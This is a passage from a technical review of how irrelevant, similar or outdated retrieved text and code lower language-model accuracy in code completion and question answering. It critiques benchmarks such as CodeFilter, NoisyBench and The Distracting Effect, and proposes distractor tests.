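Liu's account of why length matters so little rests on how attention works. The share of attention that goes to the needed text is

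a = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(s_j)),

where s is the attention score of the needed text and the s_j are the scores of everything else. Suppose the needed text scores 10, and 1,000 unrelated tokens score 0. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the needed text keeps 96% of the attention. Three competitors that also score 10 would reduce its share to 25%. On this account, a few similar pieces of code do more harm than thousands of unrelated tokens.

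The experiment supports the part about unrelated text better than the part about competitors. Sentences about other secret codes did little harm in short prompts. Most of the damage came from sentences that gave the river a different code, and even an ideal model would have had to guess because nothing in the prompt indicated which code was right. Source code usually does contain a clue, such as the import line that determines which of two `parse_date` functions a program uses. Liu's models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters in the retrieval tests, and copying a number requires no reasoning. Liu tested reasoning with visible neutral text only up to about 4,000 tokens, so length itself may still impair reasoning in longer prompts.

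In larger models, any such effect was already fairly small in 2025. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 3.1 points on HumanEval, 1.0 on general knowledge and 7.0 on mathematics problems. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on general knowledge fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, but that is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, random documents did little harm to GPT-5 mini's performance, though prompts with two added documents had a median length of about 85 pages.

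Du and colleagues also tried a remedy that relies on accurate copying, in which the model first recites the relevant information, then answers from that recitation in a new, short prompt. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays from 35.5% to 66.7%. The remedy works only if the model can tell which text is relevant, which is much easier among essays than among similar pieces of code.

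### Evidence from newer models

The models in *Sense and Sensitivity* date from 2024 and early 2025, and those in the LongContextCodeQA experiments from 2024 and 2025. No SemTrace results appear to have been published for the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is mixed and comes from tasks other than code question answering.

Long irrelevant input can also lower the scores of models that reason before they answer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that scores on olympiad mathematics problems fell by 9% for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, 12% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. In some conditions, the models produced up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens for the same problems. For code, shorter reasoning would matter most on questions that require following a value through several functions.

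Position effects have shrunk in some conditions but haven't disappeared. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem either at the end of a prompt or in the middle, among similar problems. When the surrounding problems came with solutions, three of four newer models did almost equally well at both positions in 64,000-token prompts. The fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32 points, compared with 88 for the older MiMo-v2-Flash. All four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points when the surrounding problems had no solutions.

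Some of those errors may have occurred because the models solved the wrong problem. When the problem was in the middle of the prompt, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. When an 8,000-token prompt repeated the problem at the end, all nine models did about as well as when the problem appeared only at the end. Developers usually put their question at the end of a prompt or in a separate message, so this kind of error should be less common in code question answering.

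*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested some of the most recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each prompt listed scientific papers with their references and asked whether a chain of citations connected one paper to another. The rest of the prompt contained code, essays, books, Wikipedia articles or citation records from unconnected papers. Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the chain, but the kind of filler had no reliable effect. With 16 or 32 papers in the chain, the GPT-5.6 models did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, mostly because they answered "no". Filler can't lower a score already at chance, so the hardest questions can't show whether it distracts the models. A noise test for current models needs questions they can answer reliably with the gold code but not without it.

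## Which retrieved chunks help or harm: CodeFilter and code completion

A test that adds many irrelevant chunks at once measures only their combined effect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each retrieved chunk separately in *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*. Most chunks made little difference, but a few, concentrated in about a fifth of the tasks, did serious harm.

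### The completion task

In repository-level code completion, a model writes the missing code in a file that a developer has partly written, and this code often depends on other files. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the program should place an order by calling `processPurchase(product, quantity)`, a method of a class in another file. The model calls `processData` instead because it relies on the method signatures in the file it is completing, which shows that even the code a developer is working on can distract the model.

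Li and colleagues used RepoEval, a benchmark built from Python projects. Its RepoEval-API part has 1,600 tasks in which the missing code calls a function defined elsewhere in the project. Their search tool cut the other files into overlapping ten-line chunks and ranked them by Jaccard similarity to the ten lines before the missing code. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens that two pieces of code share, divided by the number that appear in either. The prompt contained the top ten chunks and the code before and after the missing part. A completion counted as an exact match only if it was identical to the developer's code.

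### Scoring one chunk

The score compares how likely the model is to write the developer's code with and without a given chunk. A model assigns a probability to each token in turn, and the log-likelihood L of a piece of code is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The score for a chunk c is meant to be

S(c) = [L(with c) − L(without c)] / |L(without c)|.

Li and colleagues call a chunk positive (helpful) if its score is above +10%, negative (harmful) if it is below −5%, and neutral otherwise.

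Suppose the missing line in the invented accounting program is `due_date = parse_date(due, strict=False)`. Without any retrieved code, the model gives this line a log-likelihood of −4.0, or a probability of 1.8%. The table shows how three retrieved chunks might affect this.

| Added chunk | Log-likelihood | Probability (%) | Score (%) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current definition of `parse_date` | −2.5 | 8.2 | +37.5 | Helpful |
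| A test that calls `parse_date` without `strict` | −4.4 | 1.2 | −10.0 | Harmful |
| Code for drawing charts | −4.1 | 1.7 | −2.5 | Neutral |

The formula in the paper lacks the absolute value in the denominator. Because log-likelihoods are negative, this reverses the sign of every score, so the definition of `parse_date` would score −37.5% and count as harmful. This is probably a misprint, because accuracy rose when Li and colleagues removed the chunks they had labelled harmful. With the signs reversed, they would have removed the helpful chunks.

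Dividing by the original log-likelihood makes the thresholds stricter for some tasks than for others. If the model gives the right code a probability of 61%, a chunk that lowers this to 59% counts as harmful, though it would rarely change what the model writes. If the log-likelihood starts at −20, a chunk has to cut the probability by almost two-thirds to count as harmful. A harmful label therefore doesn't mean that the chunk caused an error. The thresholds came from trial and error on separate validation tasks, and different ones would have given different shares of helpful and harmful chunks.

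### Harm in a fifth of the tasks

On RepoEval-API, 15% of the top ten chunks were helpful, 5.6% were harmful and 79% were neutral. Only about half of the tasks had any helpful chunks, and 19.81% had at least one harmful chunk. Li and colleagues then removed the neutral chunks, the harmful chunks or both, and measured the exact-match rate of StarCoderBase-3B, a 3-billion-parameter code model.

| | Harmful chunks kept (%) | Harmful chunks removed (%) |
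|---|---|---|
| Neutral chunks kept | 47.27 | 49.96 |
| Neutral chunks removed | 47.02 | 49.47 |

Removing the neutral chunks shortened the retrieved code by about four-fifths but changed accuracy by at most half a point. Length evidently had little effect on accuracy in these prompts, which had room for about 3,000 tokens of retrieved code.

Removing the harmful chunks raised accuracy by 2.69 points, or about 43 tasks. The other prompts stayed the same, and so did the model's answers to them, because it always chose the most likely next token. All 43 additional matches must therefore come from the roughly 317 tasks that had a harmful chunk. On those tasks, accuracy rose by

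2.69 / 0.1981 = 13.6 points.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if all 317 results had changed in one direction or the other, McNemar's z would still be 43/√317, or about 2.4.

Averaging over all tasks makes this harm look five times smaller than it was on the tasks where it occurred. Averaging over single chunks would hide it even more, since only about one in 18 retrieved chunks was harmful. The small losses on SWE-QA could hide the same pattern. If gemma-3-4b-it's loss of 1.37 points came entirely from a fifth of the questions, the average loss on those questions would be about 7 points.

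A filter could gain the 13.6 points if it had the right answer in advance. Li and colleagues labelled a chunk harmful if it made the developer's code less likely, and they appear to have used the same 3-billion-parameter model for the labels and for this test. Removing those chunks was therefore almost bound to help that model. Different chunks might harm another model.

### A filter that doesn't know the answer

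A working assistant has to judge the chunks before it knows the right code. CodeFilter is a model that Li and colleagues trained to do this, using about 43,000 completion tasks and more than 400,000 labelled chunks from nearly 6,000 Python projects. It works in four steps:

1. It decides whether the open file already contains enough information. If so, it writes the code straight away.
2. Otherwise, it reads the retrieved chunks in order and predicts whether each is helpful, neutral or harmful.
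3. It keeps only the helpful ones, and after each of these it decides again whether it has enough.
4. It writes the missing code.

This shortened the retrieved code by nearly 80%. The next table gives exact-match rates for the RepoEval-API tasks with at least one harmful chunk.

| Retrieved code | StarCoderBase-7B (%) | CodeLlama-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.02 | 10.24 |
| All ten chunks | 10.63 | 9.84 |
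| Chunks selected by CodeFilter | 22.83 | 20.47 |

(The number of these tasks is unclear. The paper's introduction implies 317, a later section gives 285, and the percentages in this table fit 254.)

On 254 tasks, StarCoderBase-7B's exact matches rose from 27 to 58. Li and colleagues point out that using all ten chunks was worse than using none, but the difference is a single task for each model. When the models saw only the code before the gap, using all ten chunks was better than using none. The harmful chunks seem to have mostly cancelled the benefit of the helpful ones.

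Filtering doesn't account for all of CodeFilter's gains, because training also gave it practice at completing code. Li and colleagues used the same data to train RepoFormer, a simpler system that decides only whether to retrieve code. On all RepoEval-API tasks, the 3-billion-parameter version of RepoFormer scored 49.22% and CodeFilter scored 50.59%, compared with 47.27% for the untrained model with all ten chunks. RepoFormer therefore achieved more than half of CodeFilter's improvement without choosing between chunks.

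They also passed CodeFilter's selected chunks to models that had not been trained as filters. CodeLlama-7B improved from 47.59% to 49.22%, compared with 51.53% when they trained it as a filter itself. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model they tried, improved from 54.88% to 55.03%, or about two more tasks. Its gain may be small because stronger models are better at ignoring harmful chunks, or because a filter trained on a small model's labels selects the wrong chunks for a larger one.

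One of their examples shows that a chunk's helpfulness can depend only loosely on its subject. The task was to complete a test for `WildFunction`, a class in the mathematics library SymPy, and the correct code creates the object with `WildFunction('f')`. CodeFilter kept the class's documentation. It also kept a chunk from some tests of differential equations, apparently because the line `f = Function('f')` shows how to create a similar object. It rejected a chunk about intervals that Li and colleagues blame for the untrained model's wrong answer. A person labelling chunks by subject would probably have called both the differential equations chunk and the intervals chunk irrelevant.

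### Chunks that work only together

Scoring chunks one at a time misses those that help only in combination. Suppose one chunk declares a function and another shows how to use it. If neither chunk alone changes the log-likelihood of the right code, but together they raise it by 1.5, Li and colleagues' method would label both neutral.

*RepoShapley* (Huo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. A chunk's Shapley value is the improvement from adding it to the prompt, averaged over every order in which the chunks could be added. In the example, whichever chunk comes first adds nothing and the other adds 1.5, so each has a Shapley value of 0.75 and would count as helpful.

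Ten chunks have 1,024 possible sets, too many to run through a model for every training task. Huo and colleagues therefore estimate a set's value from the sum of its chunks' individual scores. But this estimate always rises with the sum, so the Shapley values have the same signs and order as the individual scores. In the example, both Shapley values would again be zero.

The information about combinations comes from the final step, where the model writes the code with several sets of chunks, including some pairs and triples, and Huo and colleagues keep the set that works best. Their full method reached an exact-match rate of 53.62% on RepoEval-API with StarCoderBase-1B, compared with 48.46% when they trained on single-chunk labels. Without the final step, it reached only 36.15%. Testing actual combinations clearly matters, but the experiment provides little support for the Shapley values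 themselves.

### Why more retrieved code can still help

Although some retrieved chunks do harm, Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* that retrieving more code helped on average. They tested 864 settings, combining four ways of splitting files with four search tools, five models of 6 to 9 billion parameters, and several chunk and prompt sizes. On RepoEval, raising the limit on retrieved code from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens (a fourfold increase, though their abstract calls it doubling) improved exact match by 0.7 to 4.2 points, depending on how they split the files. Changing the search tool made a difference of at most 1.11 points.

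Some of the additional code was relevant. Wu and colleagues always retrieved ten chunks, and at a typical size of 2,000 characters, excluding spaces, only three or four of them fit within 2,048 tokens. The higher limit let in the rest, including any helpful chunks that the search tool had ranked low. Comparing the two pipeline settings therefore means adding gold code and distractors together. The improvement means that the added code helped more than it harmed overall, but some of it could still have done harm.

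In Li and colleagues' results, retrieved chunks both help and harm. StarCoderBase-3B scored 39.09% on RepoEval-API with no retrieved code, 47.27% with all ten chunks, and 49.96% with the harmful ones removed. Using all the chunks was much better than using none, but the harmful ones took away about a quarter of the possible gain. There were nearly three helpful chunks for every harmful one, so adding chunks would stop improving the score only if the average harmful chunk lowered it almost three times as much as the average helpful chunk raised it.

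Most of the benefit of longer prompts came from the first increase, from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. On a second benchmark, CrossCodeEval, some of the longest prompts did worse than the best shorter ones, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of noise. On SWE-bench, Claude 2 fixed fewer bugs as BM25 supplied more files.

### When similar code misleads

Similar code did much more harm when models had to write whole functions. In *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of a function and three kinds of information: the code before it in the same file, the project functions that the correct solution calls, and the five most similar pieces of code in the project. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini's first attempt at a problem in the CoderEval benchmark passed every test.

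| Other information in the prompt | Without similar code (%) | With similar code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 18.26 | 20.00 |
| Preceding code | 30.43 | 14.35 |
| Functions to call | 25.65 | 22.17 |
| Preceding code and functions to call | 36.52 | 19.57 |

Gu and colleagues put the harm at "up to 15%", but the largest drops in the table are 16 to 17 percentage points, about half the original success rate. On a second benchmark, RepoExec, similar code lowered the success rate by 6 to 8 points when the prompt also contained the preceding code.

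Adding similar code hurt GPT-4o mini most when the prompt already had the most useful information. With only a description, the model's performance had little room to fall, and the similar code may occasionally have supplied something it needed. But similar code hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash on CoderEval even when the prompt had only the description. The last row comes closest to a noisy-oracle test, because its prompt already contains much of what the solution requires.

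These pieces of code were also unusually similar to the target, because Gu and colleagues chose them using the correct solution, which a real search tool wouldn't have. They didn't try random code of the same length, so longer prompts could explain some of the loss.

Gu and colleagues suggest why similar code is more useful for completion. When only a line or two is missing, the project often contains a line that follows the same pattern, and the model can adapt it. A whole function with the same purpose is much rarer. The search tool usually finds a function that looks similar but does something else instead, and a model that imitates it will fail the tests.

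### Search tools and code that doesn't work

A search tool can do little to keep such code out of the prompt. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Retrieval* with programming contest problems. They had two language models write solutions in five programming languages and ran each solution to see whether it worked. They then used eleven embedding models to search the collection for solutions to a given problem. A hard negative was a solution to the right problem that had failed its tests.

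Xue and colleagues took the searches whose top ten results included both a working and a failed solution, and counted how often a failed one ranked above every working one. This "hard-negative intrusion rate" was above 55% for all eleven models. One of the strongest models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, had a rate of 64%, partly because it found more solutions to the right problem, including failed ones.

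For comparison, if a search returned two failed and two working solutions in random order, a failed one would come first half the time. With two failed and one working, a failed one would come first two-thirds of the time. Since only 31% of the solutions in the collection worked, rates of 55% to 64% are about what to expect from tools that find code for the right problem but don't distinguish working solutions from failed ones.

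The rate covers only searches that returned both working and failed solutions, so it doesn't measure how often search results in general contain misleading code. Xue and colleagues also didn't ask a model to use the results. A failed solution ranked first does no harm if the model recognises the error or relies on a working solution ranked lower. Contest solutions are also an extreme case, because few projects contain several broken versions of the same function, although many contain an outdated version.

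### From completion to question answering

The 15% and 5.6% shares probably don't apply to questions. Li and colleagues' search tool used the ten lines before the gap, which may have little to do with what the developer was about to write. A question usually describes its subject, which gives the search tool more to match. But completion can benefit from any chunk with the right pattern, as the SymPy example shows. A line from an unrelated test can show a model how to create an object, but it wouldn't help the model answer a question about what happens to an invoice with an impossible date.

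In this respect, answering questions about behaviour is closer to writing whole functions. The answer depends on what a particular piece of code does, and similar code often does something different. Similar code should therefore help less with questions than with completion, and could do more harm. But the large losses Gu and colleagues report may overstate the danger to written answers, because one wrong line can make a function, like a patch, fail its tests.

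What could well carry over is the concentration of harm in a minority of cases. Li and colleagues suggest using their measure for question answering but didn't try it. SWE-QA would be a convenient place to start, because every question has a single correct letter and open models report the probability of each letter. For a distractor c, the tester would calculate

D(c) = log P(correct letter | question, gold chunks, c) − log P(correct letter | question, gold chunks).

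The gold chunks appear in both terms, so a distractor doesn't score higher for repeating information the model already has. A plain difference also avoids the sign error and the uneven thresholds. With nine distractors per question, the test would take about 91,000 short prompts. It would show whether SWE-QA's small losses come from slight harm on most questions or serious harm on a few. It would also identify distractors that contain useful code, because those would tend to have positive scores. The tester would also have to try some pairs to catch chunks that mislead only in combination.

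Written answers are harder to score this way because there are many ways to phrase a correct explanation. A chunk could make a reference answer more likely just by containing the same words, even if it led the model to the wrong conclusion. A tester would instead have to let the model answer with and without each chunk and check the facts in both answers.

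## Hard negatives written for each question: NoisyBench and the distracting effect

Irrelevant code lowered accuracy on SWE-QA by at most 1.4 points, but losses were much larger in tests with irrelevant text. In *Lost in the Noise*, from January 2026, the score of Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 87.3% to 37.4% on one set of questions. Text distractors do more harm partly because they often contain a ready-made wrong answer. The rest of the gap comes from how the testers chose the distractors and calculated the scores.

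### How NoisyBench works

Seongyun Lee and four colleagues built NoisyBench from 11 existing datasets. Three ask questions about documents, three test reasoning, and three look for social bias or signs of self-awareness and self-preservation. In the other two, the model handles customer requests with software tools. Each of the 2,766 questions comes in four versions:

- The clean version has no distractors.
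- The random-document version adds 100 unrelated documents.
- The random-chat version adds 20 unrelated chatbot conversations.
- The hard-negative version adds text that resembles the question.

Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote one hard negative for each question in eight of the datasets. Lee and colleagues instructed it to write a long document that repeats surface details of the problem and typical mistakes without changing the correct answer. For the three document datasets (MuSiQue, MultihopRAG and SealQA), they used the hard negatives the datasets already had.

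They then had a language model check whether each written distractor changed the question or gave away the answer, and discarded 2.7% of the samples. This filter is weak because both published prompts describe the distractor as an "incorrect option", and one asks whether it is the same type of thing as the correct answer, such as a date if the answer is a date. That check suits a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, but these distractors are documents, most of them longer than 12,000 tokens.

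The scores also differ from ordinary accuracy. For most datasets they are pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and k is 8 unless the original dataset specifies another number. If a model has a chance p of success on each attempt,

pass@8 = 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

If the chance of a correct answer on a single attempt falls from 25% to 5%, pass@8 falls from 90% to 34%, but if it falls from 90% to 50%, pass@8 stays above 99%. The same distractors can therefore have a large or very small effect on pass@8, depending on how accurate the model was without them.

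### Two datasets, two patterns

MuSiQue's questions require facts from several paragraphs. GPQA-Diamond has difficult multiple-choice science questions that need no documents. The table gives scores on both for Gemini-2.5-Pro and for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

| Model | Dataset | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
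| | GPQA | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MuSiQue | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| | GPQA | 78.2 | 75.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 |

On GPQA, random documents hurt Gemini almost as much as hard negatives did, so most of the loss had little to do with how relevant the documents looked. On MuSiQue, random documents lowered its score by 2.3 points and hard negatives lowered it by 49.9. But those hard negatives came with the dataset, so the result doesn't show how distractors that a model writes for each question would affect Gemini.

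The spread between models is also suspicious. On MultihopRAG, hard negatives lowered Gemini's score from 84.0 to 33.0 but gpt-oss-120b's only from 77.0 to 72.4. Five of the seven models scored between 26 and 33 with these distractors. The two exceptions, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, were also the only two that Lee and colleagues ran through the hosting company Together AI, so a difference in set-up may explain some of the gap. They report 28.0 for Qwen3-30B-A3B on this test in their main results, but 61.0 in their training results for the model before they trained it. Unless they used two versions of the model, something other than the distractors caused this 33-point difference.

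### The 80% headline

The abstract reports a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models. The 80% figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives, a relative drop of 80.6%. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average fell by 38.3%.

The averages are harmonic means,

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ),

in which one score near zero can outweigh all the others. The small model scored 0.8 on the retail tool-use task, down from 10.2. That one score supplies 1.25 of the 1.74 in the denominator. If it had been 1.7, the model's score with random documents, the average would have been 10.2 and the headline 69%. Leaving the task out reduces the fall to 51%, and an ordinary average of all 11 scores falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. This is still a large loss, but not one of 80%.

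Lee and colleagues write that random distractors are enough to cause misalignment, but the figures they cite come from the hard-negative condition. The figures are scores on BBQ, a social bias dataset that includes questions the text doesn't answer, such as which of a lawyer and a bartender did well at school. A model that picks the lawyer is relying on a stereotype. With hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents and chats, these models' scores fell by only 4 to 10 points.

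Some written distractors may also seem to add facts to the question. One BBQ question mentions store security staff talking to a bartender and a psychologist, and asks which of the two was not involved in theft. The hard negative repeats the opening sentence and then describes a theft at the store. A model could easily take this for the rest of the story.

### Longer reasoning, agents and model size

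Lee and colleagues studied longer reasoning by generating five answers to each question and sorting them by length. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on some datasets and less accurate on others. With hard negatives, they were less accurate on every dataset tested. Comparing answers to the same question rules out the explanation that hard questions need longer answers. It doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors, since a model that has already made a mistake may write more. A stronger test would set the amount of reasoning in advance.

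They also found that models wrote more reasoning and did worse when the distractor was more similar to the question. *Reasoning Shift* found that long irrelevant input shortened the reasoning. The two results are compatible if models skim unrelated text but examine text that looks relevant.

When Lee and colleagues gave the models tools such as a retriever and a calculator, the models scored higher on the clean questions but lower in all three noisy conditions than they did without tools. They suggest that agents rely on what their tools return and carry errors from one step to the next, though they didn't test these causes separately.

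Their experiment compares model sizes within a single family, which SWE-QA does not do. Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters generally lost less performance to irrelevant text as they got larger. The biggest improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were almost identical.

### Training a model to pick out the useful text

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on three open models, including a prompt designed for working with many documents and fine-tuning on example answers to questions with distractors. They also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. One version based the reward mainly on the final answer. A second, called Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), also rewarded the model for copying or paraphrasing the useful passage in its reasoning.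 The table gives the harmonic averages with hard negatives.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompt | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for the answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reward for the answer and the useful passage | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers, and RARE added about two points. The 8-billion-parameter model's average quadrupled, but this is the near-zero score at work again. Its ordinary average rose from 26.8 to 42.4. (The largest gain reported for Qwen3-4B, 55% with random documents, appears to be an error. The 11 scores in that row give an average of 44.6, not the printed 55.5, so the gain is 25%.)

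It isn't clear how much of this gain is robustness. Models trained with RARE also improved on the clean questions, so some of the gain is general skill. The training distractors came from the same procedure as most of the test distractors, so a model may have learned to recognise their style, much as Jia and Liang's system learned to ignore the last sentence. MuSiQue is a useful check because its hard negatives came from elsewhere. On it, RARE raised Qwen3-4B's score only from 17.5 to 20.5, while the simpler reward raised it to 22.4.

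### Measuring how distracting a passage is

In *The Distracting Effect*, presented at the ACL conference in 2025, Chen Amiraz and three colleagues score passages one at a time. They give a model a question q and an irrelevant passage p, tell it to answer only from the passage, and ask it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. The distracting effect is the probability that it answers anyway:

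DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

A score near 0 means the model identifies the passage as useless, and a score near 1 means the passage almost always misleads it. The score doesn't depend on the probability of the correct answer, unlike the scores used to train CodeFilter. But every passage gets a high score if the model doesn't follow the instruction, as happened with the small model Falcon-3-3B.

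They collected candidate passages in three ways:

- A standard search tool ranked Wikipedia passages, with or without a second model to reorder the top 20. They took the first passage that didn't contain or imply the answer.
- An "answer-skewed" search subtracted the vector of the correct answer from the vector of the question, to find text on the same subject that avoids the answer.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote four types of passage: one on a related topic, one about a hypothetical situation with a different answer, one that mentions a wrong answer while denying it, and one that presents a wrong answer as uncertain.

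The same passages tended to distract different models. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.76 between pairs of models in *Beyond Relevance*, a short version of the work. They conclude that distraction is an intrinsic property of a passage. A correlation of 0.47 is too weak to support that, but it does suggest that distractors chosen with one model would be a reasonable test of another.

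The distracting effect is measured without the gold passage, so they also checked whether it predicts harm when the gold passage is present. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.3-70B scored 81.1% with the gold passage alone. Adding a passage with a distracting effect below 0.2 lowered this to 80.1%, and adding one above 0.8 lowered it to 75.2%. Across seven models, adding a single highly distracting passage lowered scores by between 5.9 and 11.5 points.

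Amiraz and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on 800 questions with five passages each. The passages came from ordinary search, from search with reordering, or from a "hard" set that used the most distracting passages they had. Training on the hard set raised overall accuracy by up to about 7.5 points compared with training on ordinary search results. The next table separates the Natural Questions results for Llama-3.1-8B by whether the prompt contained a relevant passage.

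| Training passages | Relevant passage present (%) | No relevant passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 | 12.8 |
| Ordinary search | 62.4 | 21.0 |
| Search with reordering | 63.2 | 19.9 |
| Hard set | 59.8 | 32.0 |

The benefit of training on the hard set comes entirely from questions with no relevant passage, where the model has to ignore the passages in the prompt and answer from memory. Half of the hard training examples were deliberately built this way, so the model may have learned to rely more on its memory. When a relevant passage was present, as in a noisy-oracle test, training on ordinary search results worked better. The hard set's advantage would probably disappear for questions about private code, which a model can't have memorised.

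### Written, selected and retrieved distractors

Distractors written to mislead test a worst case, while passages returned by a search tool show what a user is likely to see. But a passage written to mislead may not do so. In *The Distracting Effect*, reordered search results distracted Llama-3.1-8B more on average than any of the four written types on three of the four datasets. In one example, a small Llama model was asked when the series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. It answered with the date of a later English version, taken from a retrieved passage, even though the gold passage was also in the prompt.

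How the passages were selected matters more than who wrote them. The losses of 5.9 to 11.5 points come from passages selected for scoring above 0.8, so they overstate the harm an average search result would do. Still, Llama-3.3-70B lost 5.9 points to one such passage and only 0.1 on SWE-QA. The *One Piece* question suggests why. Its prompt contained the wrong date and the model could give it as its answer, whereas SWE-QA's answer options rarely include what a distractor implies.

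Distractors can cause large losses even when they aren't selected for harm. *Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) tested HotpotQA with its original distractors, which resemble the question in wording. Llama 3.1 70B scored 79.2 F1 with the gold paragraphs alone, 71.0 with the two most similar distractors added, and 58.6 with all of them, usually eight. The 20-point loss probably occurs because the model has to combine facts from two paragraphs and write the answer without options. Length and selection for harm can't explain it, since the prompts are short and the distractors are ordinary retrieved text.

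Added text also changes far more answers when it contradicts the gold text. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, wrote two misleading statements for each of 959 multiple-choice questions. Both named the same wrong option, but one was a true statement about a different year, place or thing, while the other falsely gave that option as the answer to the question. They counted how often six models abandoned an answer they had known without any context. With the gold statement present, the true statement changed 0.9% of these answers and the false one 21.0%. False statements changed 38.1% of answers when they came before the gold statement, but 3.9% when they came after it.

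The 0.9% tempers the larger figures, because the models seldom chose the matching option even though it was available. But avoiding it was easier here because the models could already answer the questions correctly and each statement explicitly named its year or place, whereas an old function is seldom labelled as old.

Retrieved distractors can also do harm through their number. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, filled prompts of 128,000 tokens with varying mixtures of easy passages and similar ones found by BM25. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, 58% of the total drop in performance had occurred by the time similar passages made up 10% of the distractors. At 100 to 150 tokens per passage, that 10% is about a hundred passages, so a code assistant that retrieves ten chunks is well below the range they measured.

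### Equivalents in code

Misleading code would be easy to build from an outdated version of a function or from a different function with the same name. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, tested outdated versions, but for code completion rather than question answering. In five Python projects, they found 17 functions whose arguments had changed between versions, and asked two models to write a call to each. The table shows how many of the 17 calls used the old arguments.

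| Retrieved code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Current version | 0 | 0 |
| Old version | 15 | 13 |
| Both versions, in either order | 4 | 5 |

Old code on its own clearly misled the models. Without any retrieved code, they usually failed too, but they didn't produce the outdated call. The evidence is weaker for the row with both versions, which is the noisy-oracle test. Four or five changes out of 17, all in one direction, give p-values of 0.13 and 0.06 under the exact McNemar test. Weng and colleagues also removed every label that would have shown which version was current, so even a careful programmer might have had to guess.

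Nobody appears to have published a test that adds a same-named function as a distractor. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes a related experiment, which swaps the names inside the code but keeps its behaviour the same. This tests whether a model relies on names over logic, but not whether it can choose between two functions. The failed contest solutions that Xue and colleagues collected could serve as raw material for a test with same-named distractors.

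For code question answering, a tester could take a function, add a second one with the same name in another file, and run both to confirm that they give different results for the input in the question. The gold code would have to include the import line that shows which function the program uses, so that the question has one correct answer. The wrong function's result would be one of the answer options. As a control, the tester could rename the added function and leave everything else unchanged. Any extra errors in the same-name version would come from the shared name, not from the longer prompt or the added code.

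## What reaches the model in working code assistants

Noisy-oracle tests can't detect errors caused by missing code, and SWE-QA's search tool found only 45% of the gold chunks in its top ten results. The share of a real system's errors that these tests can detect therefore depends on how many come from irrelevant code rather than missing code. In the best recent data, which come from bug fixing, missing files seem to account for most of the loss.

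### Five ways to fill a prompt

In *Skip the Compressor*, Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing code for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They used 300 issues from SWE-rebench, a collection of recent Python issues, each from a different project. The model received the issue and one selection of code, then wrote a single patch, which they graded with the benchmark's tests. It could not run code or open more files. They compared these selections with a prompt that contained no code:

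- **Gold files.** The complete files that the developers' fix edited.
- **Files chosen by the model.** The model saw a list of file paths and named the files it expected to change, twice. The prompt contained the files that both answers named, plus short pieces of other code that the model asked to look up, such as the callers of a function.
- **Files ranked by BM25.** Whole Python files, excluding tests.
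- **Chunks ranked by BM25.** Mostly single functions and classes.
- **Chunks ranked by an embedding model.**

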